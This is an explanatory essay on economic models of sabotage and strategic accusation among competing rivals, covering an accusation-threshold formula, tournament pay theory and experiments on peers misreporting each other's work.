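# Economic models of sabotage and strategic accusation among competing rivals

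## How much a rival's accusation is worth: the basic calculation

Economic models of sabotage and strategic accusation describe competitors who can get ahead by harming a rival as well as by doing better themselves. One way to harm a rival is to report it for breaking a rule. Outsiders find this harm hard to judge because the report may be true, and whoever receives it has to decide how far to believe an accuser who stands to gain.

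The basic calculation involves two competitors and a controller, the body that receives accusations and decides whether to investigate, such as a regulator, a referee or a testing agency. The controller watches many competitors from outside, while a competitor knows the trade and so has some idea of what honest methods can achieve and what a violation looks like. *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2008) bases its model of antitrust lawsuits on this advantage. Firms encounter their rivals' anticompetitive practices in the ordinary course of business, and learn of them sooner and more cheaply than a government agency can.

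But the same firms want the rival to lose whether or not it did anything wrong. McAfee and colleagues give the example of Utah Pie, a small Salt Lake City company that brought an antitrust suit when three much larger national companies began selling frozen pies in its market. Utah Pie won in the Supreme Court in 1967. In their reading, the suit held off competitors that the company probably would not have stopped by competing. Private plaintiffs filed roughly nine in ten American antitrust suits between 1970 and 1995, and they were often competitors or takeover targets of the firms they sued.

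### Terms

Chowdhury and Gürtler's *Sabotage in Contests* (2015) defines a contest as a situation in which players spend resources they cannot get back to win a prize. It is usually called a tournament when prizes go by rank. Sabotage is a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning, a usage that dates to the economist Edward Lazear's 1989 work on rivalry between workers. It differs from most cheating, where the cheat illegally improves its own performance, and from punishment, where the punisher often expects no material benefit. Chowdhury and Gürtler acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are blurred. Accusations are hard to classify because a report that brings down a guilty rival both enforces a norm and damages a competitor.

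An accusation is strategic if the accuser makes it in order to benefit, whether or not the charge is true. Showing that the accuser had a motive therefore does not refute the charge.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In a separating equilibrium, players with different information behave differently. Here, a competitor accuses if it has seen evidence and stays silent if it has not. In a pooling equilibrium, competitors behave the same way whether or not they have seen evidence, so the controller learns nothing from their behavior.

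### When accusing pays

A single rule can organise the whole problem. It is a simplification made for this purpose, and it needs five quantities:

- q, the probability, in the accuser's eyes, that the rival is guilty
- B, what the accuser gains if the controller upholds the accusation
- D, what it gains from the accusation itself, whatever the truth
- F, what it pays if the controller rejects the accusation
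- c, what it pays for reporting at all, including retaliation and the exposure of its own conduct

Suppose for now that the controller investigates every accusation and never errs. The accuser then collects B with probability q and pays F with probability 1 − q. It collects D and pays c in either case. Silence brings zero. Accusing therefore pays when qB − (1 − q)F + D − c is above zero, which rearranges to

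q > q* = (F + c − D) / (B + F)

The accusation threshold, q*, is the lowest probability of guilt at which the accuser gains from accusing. If the threshold is high, the accuser needs to be nearly sure of the rival's guilt. No suspicion is needed if it is zero or below.

B and D are easy to confuse because both are gains from a rival's misfortune, but American antitrust law distinguishes them. In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company that turns the government against a competitor loses its legal protection for doing so when it uses the governmental process itself, rather than the outcome, to harm the competitor. The Court's classic example is a firm that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application with no hope of blocking the licence, only to cause expense and delay. That firm wants D. The billboard company in the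 case had lobbied for ordinances that would restrict a newcomer, and it kept its protection because it wanted the ordinances themselves, which is closer to B.

The closest published rule to this one is in Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. In that paper, an employee decides whether to file a case against the firm, given a reward for success (B), a sanction for failure (F) and retaliation by the firm (c). The model has no D, which is reasonable for an employee but much less so for a competitor. The employee knows the truth, but the court sometimes errs, so the outcome is uncertain. Any accuser cares about the chance that the accusation succeeds, and either its own doubts or the court's mistakes can lower that chance. The two rules are therefore the same if q is replaced by the chance of success and D is set to zero. The doping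 model in Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher's *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* (2003) gives an even simpler version, with only B and F, for an athlete who lost while clean.

Buccirossi and colleagues find only three possible patterns of behaviour: the employee always reports, reports only if the firm is guilty, or never reports. McAfee and colleagues find the same three for a firm deciding whether to sue a competitor. A small change can be enough to move from one pattern to another.

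### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 10%, and a rival notices a warning sign, such as an implausibly fast result, in 80% of guilty cases and 5% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are guilty, and the rival notices a sign in 80 of them. It also notices one in 45 of the 900 innocent cases. A rival that notices a sign should therefore put the probability of guilt at 80 out of 125, or 64%. If it notices none, the probability is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

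If B = 10, F = 8, c = 1 and D = 3, the threshold is 6/18, or about 0.33. This lies between the two beliefs, so the rival accuses only when it sees the sign.

To evaluate the accusation, the controller needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an accusation if the accused is guilty divided by its probability if the accused is innocent. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) uses this ratio to measure how informative a witness's report is. Here it is 0.80/0.05, or 16. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the controller multiplies the prior odds of guilt by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, so the controller's belief that the accused is guilty rises from 10% to 64%. This is the same as the rival's belief, even though the controller never saw the sign.

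Changing one payoff at a time is enough to destroy this.

| D | c | q* | The rival accuses | Likelihood ratio | Controller's belief after an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | only on the sign | 16 | 64% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | always | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.72 | never | undefined | no accusation arrives |

The rival has the same evidence in every row. With D = 9, it accuses regardless of what it has seen, so it accuses guilty and innocent competitors equally often and the controller's belief stays at the initial 10%. With c = 8, even a belief of 64% is below the threshold for accusing, so the rival stays silent despite having informative evidence.

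The rival still reports truthfully across a fair range of values in between. Holding the other numbers fixed, D can rise to about 8.6 before the rival starts accusing without the sign, and c can rise to about 6.5 before it stops accusing with the sign. B would have to rise much further, from 10 to about 255, before the rival accused without the sign. This is because an accurate controller awards B only for true accusations, and a rival with a 2.3% belief rarely expects to receive it. A large prize for winning the case is therefore a much weaker reason for distrust than a modest gain from merely bringing it.

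How common a violation is also matters. If only 1% of competitors break the rule, the same warning sign raises the rival's belief that a competitor is guilty to about 14%, which is below the original threshold of 33%, so the rival keeps quiet. If the rival reported every sign anyway, an accusation would still have a likelihood ratio of 16, but the controller should think the accused is probably innocent.

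### What the controller does not know about the accuser

In the example the controller knows the rival's payoffs, but usually it has to guess them. Suppose that nine accusers in ten have D = 3, one in ten has D = 9, and the controller cannot tell them apart. A guilty competitor is then accused 82% of the time and an innocent one 14.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to under 6, and an accusation raises the controller's estimate of the probability of guilt to 39% instead of 64%. If half of all accusers have D = 9, the estimate rises only to 16%. Even a small minority of indiscriminate accusers greatly reduces the value of an accusation, because truthful accusers so rarely accuse the innocent.

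Pei and Strulovici build this kind of uncertainty into their model. Each witness has a grudge against the accused, or an affinity with them, that the judge cannot observe, and a witness with a strong enough grudge accuses whether or not an offence took place. Witnesses also fear retaliation, but only if the accusation fails to convict, so retaliation is part of F in the notation here.

Costs and benefits alone do not distinguish honest accusers from dishonest ones. The rival that saw the sign and the rival that did not have the same B, D, F and c, and differ only in q. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, likewise assume that victims of sexual misconduct and potential libellers face the same costs and benefits. In their model, allegations have some credibility because perpetrators tend to offend repeatedly.

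Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They consider facts that the decision maker can verify, which is an easier case than a bare accusation. Even so, competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. A sophisticated decision maker who understands the issue and knows what each party wants may not need competition at all. This makes it important for a controller to find out what the accuser stands to gain.

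### When the controller can ignore an accusation

So far the controller has investigated every accusation. With a limited budget it would not, and its choice would affect whether the rival accuses. Suppose an investigation is worth its cost only if guilt is at least 30% likely. With D = 3, the outcome is the same as before. Guilt is 64% likely after an accusation, so the controller investigates, and the rival, expecting this, accuses only when it sees the sign. Neither would gain by switching, so this is a separating equilibrium.

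When D = 9, the result depends on where D comes from. If it comes from bad publicity, which follows from the accusation alone, the rival always accuses. The controller, whose estimate stays at 10%, always ignores the accusation. This is a pooling equilibrium, so neither side has a reason to change.

If D comes from the investigation, as delay and legal bills do, the controller can remove it by ignoring the accusation, and the rival then has no reason to incur c. But once the rival accuses only when it sees the sign, the controller wants to investigate again, and the rival is again tempted to accuse without it. In one stable outcome, both sides randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. With these numbers, the rival accuses whenever it sees the sign and in about 18% of cases without it, while the controller investigates about 71% of accusations. After an accusation, the controller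 puts the probability of guilt at exactly 30%. The accusation still carries some information because the controller is free to ignore it.

In the extreme case, complaining costs nothing and c and F are both zero. Then q* cannot be above zero, so any competitor with the slightest suspicion will complain, and if D is positive, so will a competitor with no suspicion at all. McAfee and colleagues treat a firm's free complaint to the government as "cheap talk", the game theorist's term for messages that cost nothing to send, and in their model the government learns nothing from it.

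### When the controller makes mistakes

If the controller makes mistakes, a much smaller B is enough to encourage accusations without evidence. Suppose the controller wrongly upholds one in ten accusations against the innocent and wrongly rejects one in ten against the guilty. A rival without the sign then has about a 12% chance of success, mostly because of the controller's errors. It still stays silent at the original payoffs, but the value of B at which it would start accusing without evidence falls from about 255 to about 43.

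The published models agree that the value of an accusation depends on the court's accuracy. In McAfee and colleagues' model, firms sue only guilty competitors if the court is accurate enough. If it is less accurate, they also sue over legal, efficient conduct, because they prefer a gamble in court to a certain loss of market share. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy is the only policy in their model that helps unambiguously. Changing the standard of proof trades wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, and can move an employee straight from always reporting to never reporting, with no range in between where the employee reports only real wrongdoing.

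### Finding the values

Each term in the formula needs its own evidence. Tournament theory provides B through the prize spread, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Experiments and sports records then test whether people do more harm to rivals as the spread grows. The doping model is relevant to q because it depends on what a losing athlete can infer about the winner. The best evidence for D is the record of competitors who used complaints and lawsuits to hurt rivals, and the best evidence for c is the cases in which rivals knew of each other's violations and kept quiet. Policy largely determines F, as well as the parts of B and c that rewards and immunity can change. Existing systems in which competitors report each other show how particular combinations of these values have worked out, and are the natural starting point for estimating the values for AI developers.

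## Estimating what a competitor gains by harming a rival

The gain from a successful accusation, B in the formula, depends on how much better a competitor does when a rival does worse. Economists first worked this out for employees competing for promotion, and others later applied the same model to lobbying, elections and sport.

### Paying by rank

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he is promoted to president, which is too sudden a rise to reflect a change in his skills. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explain the president's salary as a prize that motivates the people below him to work harder throughout their careers for a chance of winning it. Firms reward rank in this way when it is easier to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. Sales staff, whose output is easy to count, typically earn piece rates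 instead.

The basic model has two workers. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, and produces that amount plus or minus some luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger prize and the other gets the smaller one, regardless of the margin. The prize spread, W, is the difference between the two prizes.

Extra effort pays only when it turns a loss into a win, and how often that happens depends on luck. Take the difference between the two workers' luck, and let g(0) be its probability density at zero. This measures how often luck leaves two equal workers almost level. Between equal workers, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about g(0). Each worker therefore adds effort until

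marginal cost of effort = g(0) × W

where the marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Only the spread appears in this condition. Adding the same sum to both prizes makes people more willing to enter the contest but does not make them work harder once they are in it. If luck matters more, g(0) is lower, and the firm needs a larger spread to get the same effort. Some luck is necessary, though. Lazear and Rosen note that such contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

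They also prove that with risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average earnings, the right spread produces the same effort as an efficient piece rate. If a firm sets the spread too high, its workers put in effort that costs them more than it produces, and a competing firm can attract them all with a smaller spread.

### When sabotage pays

Workers in that model invest before they know whom they will face, so they have no opportunity to harm each other. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, models workers who can. If pay depends on relative performance, a worker can gain by producing more or by making a colleague produce less. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Microsoft in the 2000s, where managers rated employees against one another and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported open sabotage of other people's work, though employees more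 often did it quietly, by withholding information from colleagues.

Each worker's output is now own effort minus the rival's sabotage, s, plus luck. Worker 1 wins if

(e₁ − s₂) − (e₂ − s₁)

is greater than worker 2's advantage in luck. In this expression e₁ and s₁ both count in worker 1's favour, and by the same amount. Destroying one unit of the rival's output helps exactly as much as producing one more unit. Worker 1 therefore compares the same marginal benefit, g(0) × W, with two different marginal costs. For sabotage the condition is

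increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of sabotage × prize spread = marginal cost of sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler state this condition for any number of contestants. The cost on the right includes the effort of carrying out and hiding the sabotage, as well as the expected punishment if someone finds out. A worker who cares only about prizes and costs has no other reason to prefer honest work.

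Suppose that g(0) is 0.05, that effort costs e²/2 and that sabotage costs 5s²/2. The marginal costs are then e and 5s. Setting each equal to 0.05W gives

e = 0.05W and s = 0.01W

so sabotage is always one-fifth of effort, whatever the spread. If a unit of output is worth 1, the surplus per worker is output minus both kinds of cost:

0.05W − 0.01W − (0.05W)²/2 − 5(0.01W)²/2 = 0.04W − 0.0015W²

This is highest at W = 0.04/0.003, or about 13.3. If sabotage is impossible, the surplus is 0.05W − 0.00125W², which is highest at W = 20.

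| | Spread | Effort | Sabotage | Net output | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sabotage possible, same spread | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sabotage possible, best spread | 13.3 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

All figures are per worker. The spreads are large compared with output because luck mostly decides this contest. If the difference in luck is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 8, compared with an effort of 1. In the first row, a firm that paid out exactly what it earned would pay the winner 11 and charge the loser 9. Lazear and Rosen describe such prizes as a gamble in which both workers pay an entrance fee and the winner takes the total.

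In the second row, both workers sabotage each other, so the effects cancel and each still wins half the time. Both would be better off if neither did it, but either would gain by being the only one to sabotage.

### What compressed pay costs

Lazear proposes narrowing the pay spread, because workers who have less to gain from beating a colleague have less reason to undermine one. He concludes that some pay compression is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with each other. Personnel managers had already defended equal pay as a way to keep the peace among employees, but Lazear found this argument unsatisfactory because better workers may resent being paid like everyone else.

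A smaller spread also reduces effort. In the example, narrowing the spread from 20 to 13.3 cuts both sabotage and effort by a third, so net output falls from 0.80 to 0.53. The surplus rises only because the workers save more in costs than the firm loses in output, and the gain is less than a quarter of the surplus that sabotage had destroyed.

The result depends heavily on the cost of sabotage. If sabotage costs ks²/2, the best spread in this example is 20(k − 1)/(k + 1). At k = 20 that is about 18, close to the spread without sabotage, and at k = 2 it is below 7. At k = 1, where destroying output costs no more than producing it, the best spread is zero and the firm should not run a contest. Drago and Turnbull, whose work Chowdhury and Gürtler survey, likewise advise firms to motivate people in other ways if sabotage is a serious threat.

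Effort and sabotage need not respond to the spread in the same proportion. Amegashie (2013), in an overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, notes that narrowing the spread can even increase output if it reduces sabotage enough. In his two-stage model, nobody sabotages while the prize is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a larger prize increases sabotage but not productive effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a case in which sabotage does not depend on the spread, but it requires very restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

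### Aggressive and cooperative competitors

Lazear divides workers into hawks, who are skilled at sabotage or have few qualms about it, and doves, who are less skilled and more reluctant. The most extreme doves are "saints", who are so reluctant to sabotage a rival that they may choose to help instead. A firm would like to keep hawks away from doves, but workers have no incentive to choose the contest meant for their type.

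In Amegashie's account of the argument, hawks come to dominate the upper ranks of an organisation that promotes whoever wins. Lazear therefore thought that bonuses for individual output might suit senior managers better than pay based on comparison with their colleagues. Another remedy is to keep the candidates for promotion physically apart. Before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries, apparently because candidates working side by side at head office undermined each other more than those who worked apart.

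Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, assume that hawks find sabotage easier than honest effort, which corresponds to k below 1 in the example. Two competing hawks then destroy more than they produce. They treat this as a reason for a smaller wage gap, although by the formula above the best gap would be zero. They also look for wage compression in survey data on 1,861 white-collar employees in five Japanese industries. In industries with more hawks, as measured by the questionnaire, wages varied less among employees in their thirties but more among those in their forties. With only five industries to compare, neither pattern is strong evidence.

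A competitor willing to sabotage rivals can be less likely to win a tournament than one who refuses. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) models a tournament with semi-finals and a final, played by two hawks, who are willing to sabotage, and two doves, who refuse on principle. Each finalist has an even chance of winning, whatever its type, because finalists facing a hawk work harder to make up for the damage. But a hawk also spends resources on sabotage, so a place in the final is worth less to it than to a dove facing the same opponent. Doves therefore try harder in the semi-finals, and in one numerical example a dove wins the tournament 53% of the time. The advantage is small, and Klunover can guarantee this kind of equilibrium only when the prize is large enough, but the result weakens the assumption that whoever reached the top must have undermined others.

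### Whom contestants attack

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the basic idea to a 1954 analysis of the "truel", a duel among three people. The best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two both have reason to aim at him first. Similarly, Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that more able employees suffer more attacks, and the most able may not have the best chance of promotion.

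*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) shows why a contestant gains more from a unit of damage to a strong rival than to a weak one, provided that the distribution of luck has a fairly ordinary shape. Suppose contestant 3 can damage either the strong contestant 1 or the weak contestant 2. Overtaking one of them is useful only if contestant 3 also beats the other. If it overtakes the strong rival, it will probably beat the weak one as well, but if it overtakes the weak rival, the strong one will probably still be ahead.

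This evens out the contest. In the simplest version of Münster's model, each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, and a saboteur's costs depend only on the total amount of sabotage. If every contestant attacks every other, all of them end up with the same chance of winning. If one were more likely to win, the others could improve their own chances by shifting some sabotage towards it at no extra cost. This can hold even when abilities differ considerably. With two able contestants and one weak one, each still wins a third of the time when the weak one's costs are 2.5 times as high as the others'. If the gap is wider, nobody sabotages the weak contestant and the chances are no longer equal.

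Able contestants then have a reason to stay out. Suppose that costs rise with the square of effort and that one contestant's costs are half of another's. The abler contestant works twice as hard and bears twice the total cost of effort, but wins no more often. If all the able contestants stay out, the firm is certain to promote one of the least able. This does not happen if costs rise steeply enough, because the abler contestant's lower costs then outweigh the extra effort. The firm can also pay everyone to take part, but it then pays the weaker contestants more than they need.

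Münster adds that some people, such as newcomers who depend on colleagues for information, suffer more sabotage simply because they are easy to harm. A competitor that cannot afford a good defence may attract accusations for the same reason.

The rule that the most able contestants suffer the most sabotage has several exceptions, mostly in contests with more than one round. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) studies three players over two rounds. In the final round, the other two attack the leader if they can still catch up. If all three start level, none of them does any productive work in the first round, because nobody wants to become the leader. If they start unequal, the early attacks may fall on the weakest player instead. In *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006), able workers also hold back at first, to hide their ability. The firm can make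 later sabotage hardly worthwhile by putting most of the reward on the first period, but the less able workers may then stop trying. If it puts most of the reward on the second period, the able workers may make little effort in the first.

Players in an elimination contest have a reason to interfere in other players' matches. Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, find an equilibrium in which only the most able of four players interferes, helping the weaker player in the other semi-final to get an easier opponent in the final.

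In contests between teams, the weaker members are the better targets. Gürtler (2005), in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, gives the example of a team whose two members put in efforts of 5 and 2. The team's output is the sum of the square roots of these efforts, plus a gain that depends on their product. One unit of sabotage cancels one unit of effort. Used against the stronger member, it lowers the sum of the square roots by 0.24 and the product from 10 to 8. Used against the weaker member, it lowers the sum by 0.41 and the product from 10 to 5.

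The prize structure also affects who gets sabotaged. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that if everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize, contestants sabotage the weakest to make sure that someone else comes last. A controller can use this in judging an accusation. Leaders should attract accusations when one winner takes nearly everything, whether or not they break the rules more often than others, while those near the bottom should attract them when competitors mainly need to avoid last place.

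### Why the number of rivals matters

Sabotaging one rival improves a contestant's chances only against that rival, whereas working harder improves them against everyone. The sabotage also benefits the remaining contestants. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), which models lobbyists competing for a political favour, concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because the saboteur's share of the benefit shrinks as the number of lobbyists grows.

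The same reasoning gives a rough value for B. If a successful accusation removes a rival from the contest, then

B = prize spread × increase in the accuser's chance of winning

With n equal contestants, removing one raises everyone else's chance of winning from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). The table below uses a spread of 20 and keeps the other payoffs from the first worked example (F = 8, c = 1 and D = 3).

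| Equal contestants | Chance before | Chance after | B | Accusation threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 3.3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 0.2 | 0.73 |

In that example, a rival that noticed the warning sign put the probability of guilt at 64%. On the same evidence, it would accuse in a field of up to four but stay silent in a field of five. With five contestants, a successful accusation is worth 1 to the accuser and 3 in total to the three others who remain, but the accuser alone bears the costs and the risk, so each rival would prefer that someone else made the report. The table may understate how much larger fields discourage accusation, because D, the gain from the accusation itself, probably also shrinks when more rivals share the benefit. If D falls in proportion to B, the rival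 would stay silent even in a field of three.

Even in a large field, rivals may have reason to accuse the leader. Suppose that one of five contestants has a 60% chance of winning and the other four have 10% each. Removing the leader raises each of the others to 25%, so B is 3 and the threshold is 0.55. A contestant that is 64% sure of the leader's guilt will now accuse. If it has equally good evidence against one of the other three weaker contestants, B is only about 0.2 and it does not accuse. A controller that relies on rivals in such a field will learn about the leader's violations but very little about anyone else's.

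The effect of the number of rivals also disappears if one act harms them all at once, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note. For example, a firm could file a complaint alleging that a practice all its competitors use is illegal.

These values of B are based on the assumption that whatever chance of winning one contestant loses, the others gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this assumption is part of every sabotage model but need not hold in patent races or advertising. A scandal at one firm may also drive customers away from the whole industry. B could then be much smaller than the table shows, or even negative.

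### From sabotage to accusation

A worker who hides a colleague's files does the damage himself, but an accuser needs the controller to do it. The accuser's gain therefore depends on what the controller decides and on the penalty that follows. The accuser gains the full B if the rival is disqualified, but may gain almost nothing if the rival receives a modest fine and stays in the same position.

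If the contest is already over, B depends on what happens to the prize. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Curry and Mongrain favour taking the prize from a cheat and awarding it to someone else. They reason that this discourages cheating, because a contestant caught cheating loses the chance to move up when others are disqualified. But the practice also gives the runner-up much of their reason to accuse the winner.

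In two further models, one competitor also harms another through someone else's judgement. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) examines online contests in which entrants rate each other's work. In a numerical example from the paper, ten strong and thirty weak entrants compete for $5,000. When sabotage costs roughly 6 to 23 cents, a range described in the paper as plausible online, only the strong entrants sabotage anyone, and they target each other. Forty entrants is a large field by Konrad's reasoning, but sabotage costs so little here that even a tiny share of the benefit makes it worthwhile.

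*Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) models sabotage without a contest. Two members of a team both earn more if their project succeeds, yet each sabotages the other if the employer sets their pay afterwards. An employee who makes a colleague less productive becomes the cheaper one to rely on, so the employer pays him more to do more of the work. A commitment to equal pay removes the motive. Accusations can work in the same way, since a firm may benefit from a rival's disgrace without any formal prize if customers or public agencies then turn to it instead.

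Hiding a colleague's files works equally well whether or not the colleague is honest, but an accurate controller upholds only true accusations, so even a selfish accuser can do something useful. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a candidate who exposes an opponent's lies is committing a kind of sabotage, but also tells voters something true and makes lying less attractive. They see a similar benefit within firms when colleagues undermine someone who is trying to win promotion by flattering or bribing the boss. In both cases, the sabotage discourages effort that is harmful or wasteful. They offer these cases as illustrations, without data, and the political one assumes that the candidate's accusation is true.

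Measures against sabotage can therefore also suppress useful reports. Keeping competitors apart makes it harder for them to harm each other, but also to notice each other's violations. Narrowing the prize spread lowers B for both true and false accusations. With four equal contestants, cutting the spread from 20 to 13.3 raises the accusation threshold from 0.62 to 0.66, so the rival that is 64% sure no longer reports.

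## Testing the sabotage prediction in experiments and sport

In the models, a competitor who loses nothing by hurting a rival does so as much as possible. Experimenters can test this by letting people who compete for a prize report on each other's work, with no penalty for lying. These false reports are the closest thing to false accusations that economists have measured, although they concern a rival's performance rather than rule-breaking.

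### Misreporting a rival's work

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in groups of eight, each spend half an hour printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. (The *American Economic Review* published a later version of the paper in 2010.) The students then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, also counted and rated all the envelopes. The difference between the two sets of figures measures how far the students misreported.

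Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament sessions, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. A supervisor's assessment counted in all of these sessions, and in some the students' reports on each other counted too. In those sessions, a student who cared only about money would have reported that all seven rivals had produced nothing.

| Pay | Do peers' reports count? | Letter carrier's score | Peers' score | Difference |
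|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | in half the sessions | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| Tournament | no | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| Tournament | yes | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

The scores count each student's envelopes, adjusted for quality. When their reports could help them win the $25, students lowered their rivals' scores by about a fifth. More than half of their counts were wrong, compared with about a fifth under piece rates. Most of the misreports were small, and only nine of roughly 280 reports put a rival's output at zero.

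Almost half of the underscoring also appeared in tournaments where the reports had no effect on pay. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this part to an emotional reaction to competition. The estimate is shaky because the difference of one envelope is significant only at the 10% level. If it is right, some competitors underrate their rivals without planning to gain from it. In the accusation formula, such competitors have an inflated q and will accuse too readily even if they are sincere.

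Students were more careful when counting rivals' envelopes than when rating their quality. They systematically undercounted only when their reports mattered and the rival had produced more than they had. On average they reported a lead of four envelopes as three, which fits the prediction that contestants target whoever is ahead. They marked down quality much more freely, rating even a rival with the same output as their own about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. A low mark for handwriting can pass as an opinion, whereas anyone can recount envelopes. By the same logic, accusing a rival of carelessness leaves more room for exaggeration than accusing it of missing a filing deadline.

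Students also produced less when peers' reports counted, averaging 12.3 envelopes compared with 14.8 in the ordinary tournament. This was lower even than under piece rates. Only 60% of students in the tournament with peer reports expected their rivals to count their output correctly. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the drop in quality-adjusted output relative to piece rates disappeared, and they conclude that students held back because they expected to be cheated. However, they asked about expectations at the end of the session, and some students who had just marked down their rivals may have assumed that everyone else had done the same.

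### Why few people lie as much as they could

A model in which people care only about money cannot explain why the students stopped at a fifth. Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, add a dislike of being seen as a cheat. In their model, each player scores everyone, including themselves, and the highest total wins. The players know how good everyone really was and see who won, but not who gave which scores. If the prize is worth 1, the winner's payoff is

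1 − θ × c̃

where c̃ is the amount of cheating that the other players expect from the winner, and θ is how much the winner minds. Cheating is the amount by which a player overstates their own score plus the average amount by which they understate the others'. Losers get zero and attract no suspicion.

A player can always lie enough to win, or hold back enough to lose. If every player has some chance of winning in equilibrium, neither choice can be better, so winning, like losing, must be worth zero. It follows that c̃ = 1/θ, so players cheat only up to a limit, which is lower when they care more about their reputation. If they do not care about it at all and scores have a maximum, they all give themselves the maximum and everyone else the minimum, so everyone ties and chance decides the winner.

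For example, suppose three players deserve scores of 4, 5 and 6. Each scores the others honestly but sometimes exaggerates their own score to reach a total of 24. Honest totals would be 12, 15 and 18, so they need lies of 12, 9 and 6. If 1/θ is 3, they tell these lies with probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. With ties broken at random, their chances of winning are 16%, 22% and 62%. The best player lies most often, because a smaller lie is enough, but also wins most often, so the result is informative even though nobody is fully honest. Dufwenberg and colleagues note that players could reach the same outcome by marking their rivals down, which is closer to a false accusation.

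An experiment in Gothenburg tested the model on 140 participants. In groups of five, participants each had three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper, and then scored their own list and the other four from 0 to 10. The winner received 500 Swedish kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor each. The surest way to win was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight participants did so. On average, participants gave themselves 7.1 and the others 4.3. Part of this gap may exist because people sincerely overrate their own ideas.

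Dufwenberg and colleagues also ranked the lists by a separate measure of originality. The most original list in the group won 38% of the time, the next three won 30%, 19% and 11%, and the least original never won. If everyone had lied as much as possible, each list would have won 20% of the time. Rivals' reports were clearly better than a lottery, but the most original list still lost more often than it won.

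It is less certain that fear of exposure limited the lying. Half of the participants learned, before scoring, that everyone in the group would later see the originality scores. Two of them gave the most extreme scores possible, compared with six in the other half. The best list won in about six groups out of 14 instead of five. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and a private dislike of lying would produce much the same pattern. The theory has better support from a simpler task, in which people roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 such experiments, in which this theory was one of the two approaches that best fitted the results.

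Their model also helps explain why the students in the envelope experiment misreported the quality of rivals' work more than the number of envelopes. If observers think a player may have honestly misjudged a rival, they blame the player less for a wrong score, so the player can cheat more.

This kind of shame adds to F, the loss from a rejected accusation, in the formula for the accusation threshold, but other competitors impose it instead of the controller. In the first worked example (B = 10, F = 8 and c = 1), raising D to 12 puts the threshold below zero, so the rival accuses without any evidence. If the rival also loses 4 in standing among its peers when its accusation is rejected, the threshold becomes 1/22, or about 4.5%, and it accuses only when it has seen the warning sign. This protection works only if its peers know who made the accusation.

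Making raters visible can also discourage deserved criticism. Linus Dahlander of the business school ESMT Berlin and colleagues studied Wikipedia, where members can look up each other's complete history of evaluations. According to ESMT Berlin's *Individuals less likely to evaluate peers negatively if facing evaluation themselves* (2024), members choose whom to evaluate partly based on how they want others to see them. If every firm in an industry could trace every complaint, firms might therefore file fewer true reports as well as fewer false ones.

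### How misreporting changes with the prize

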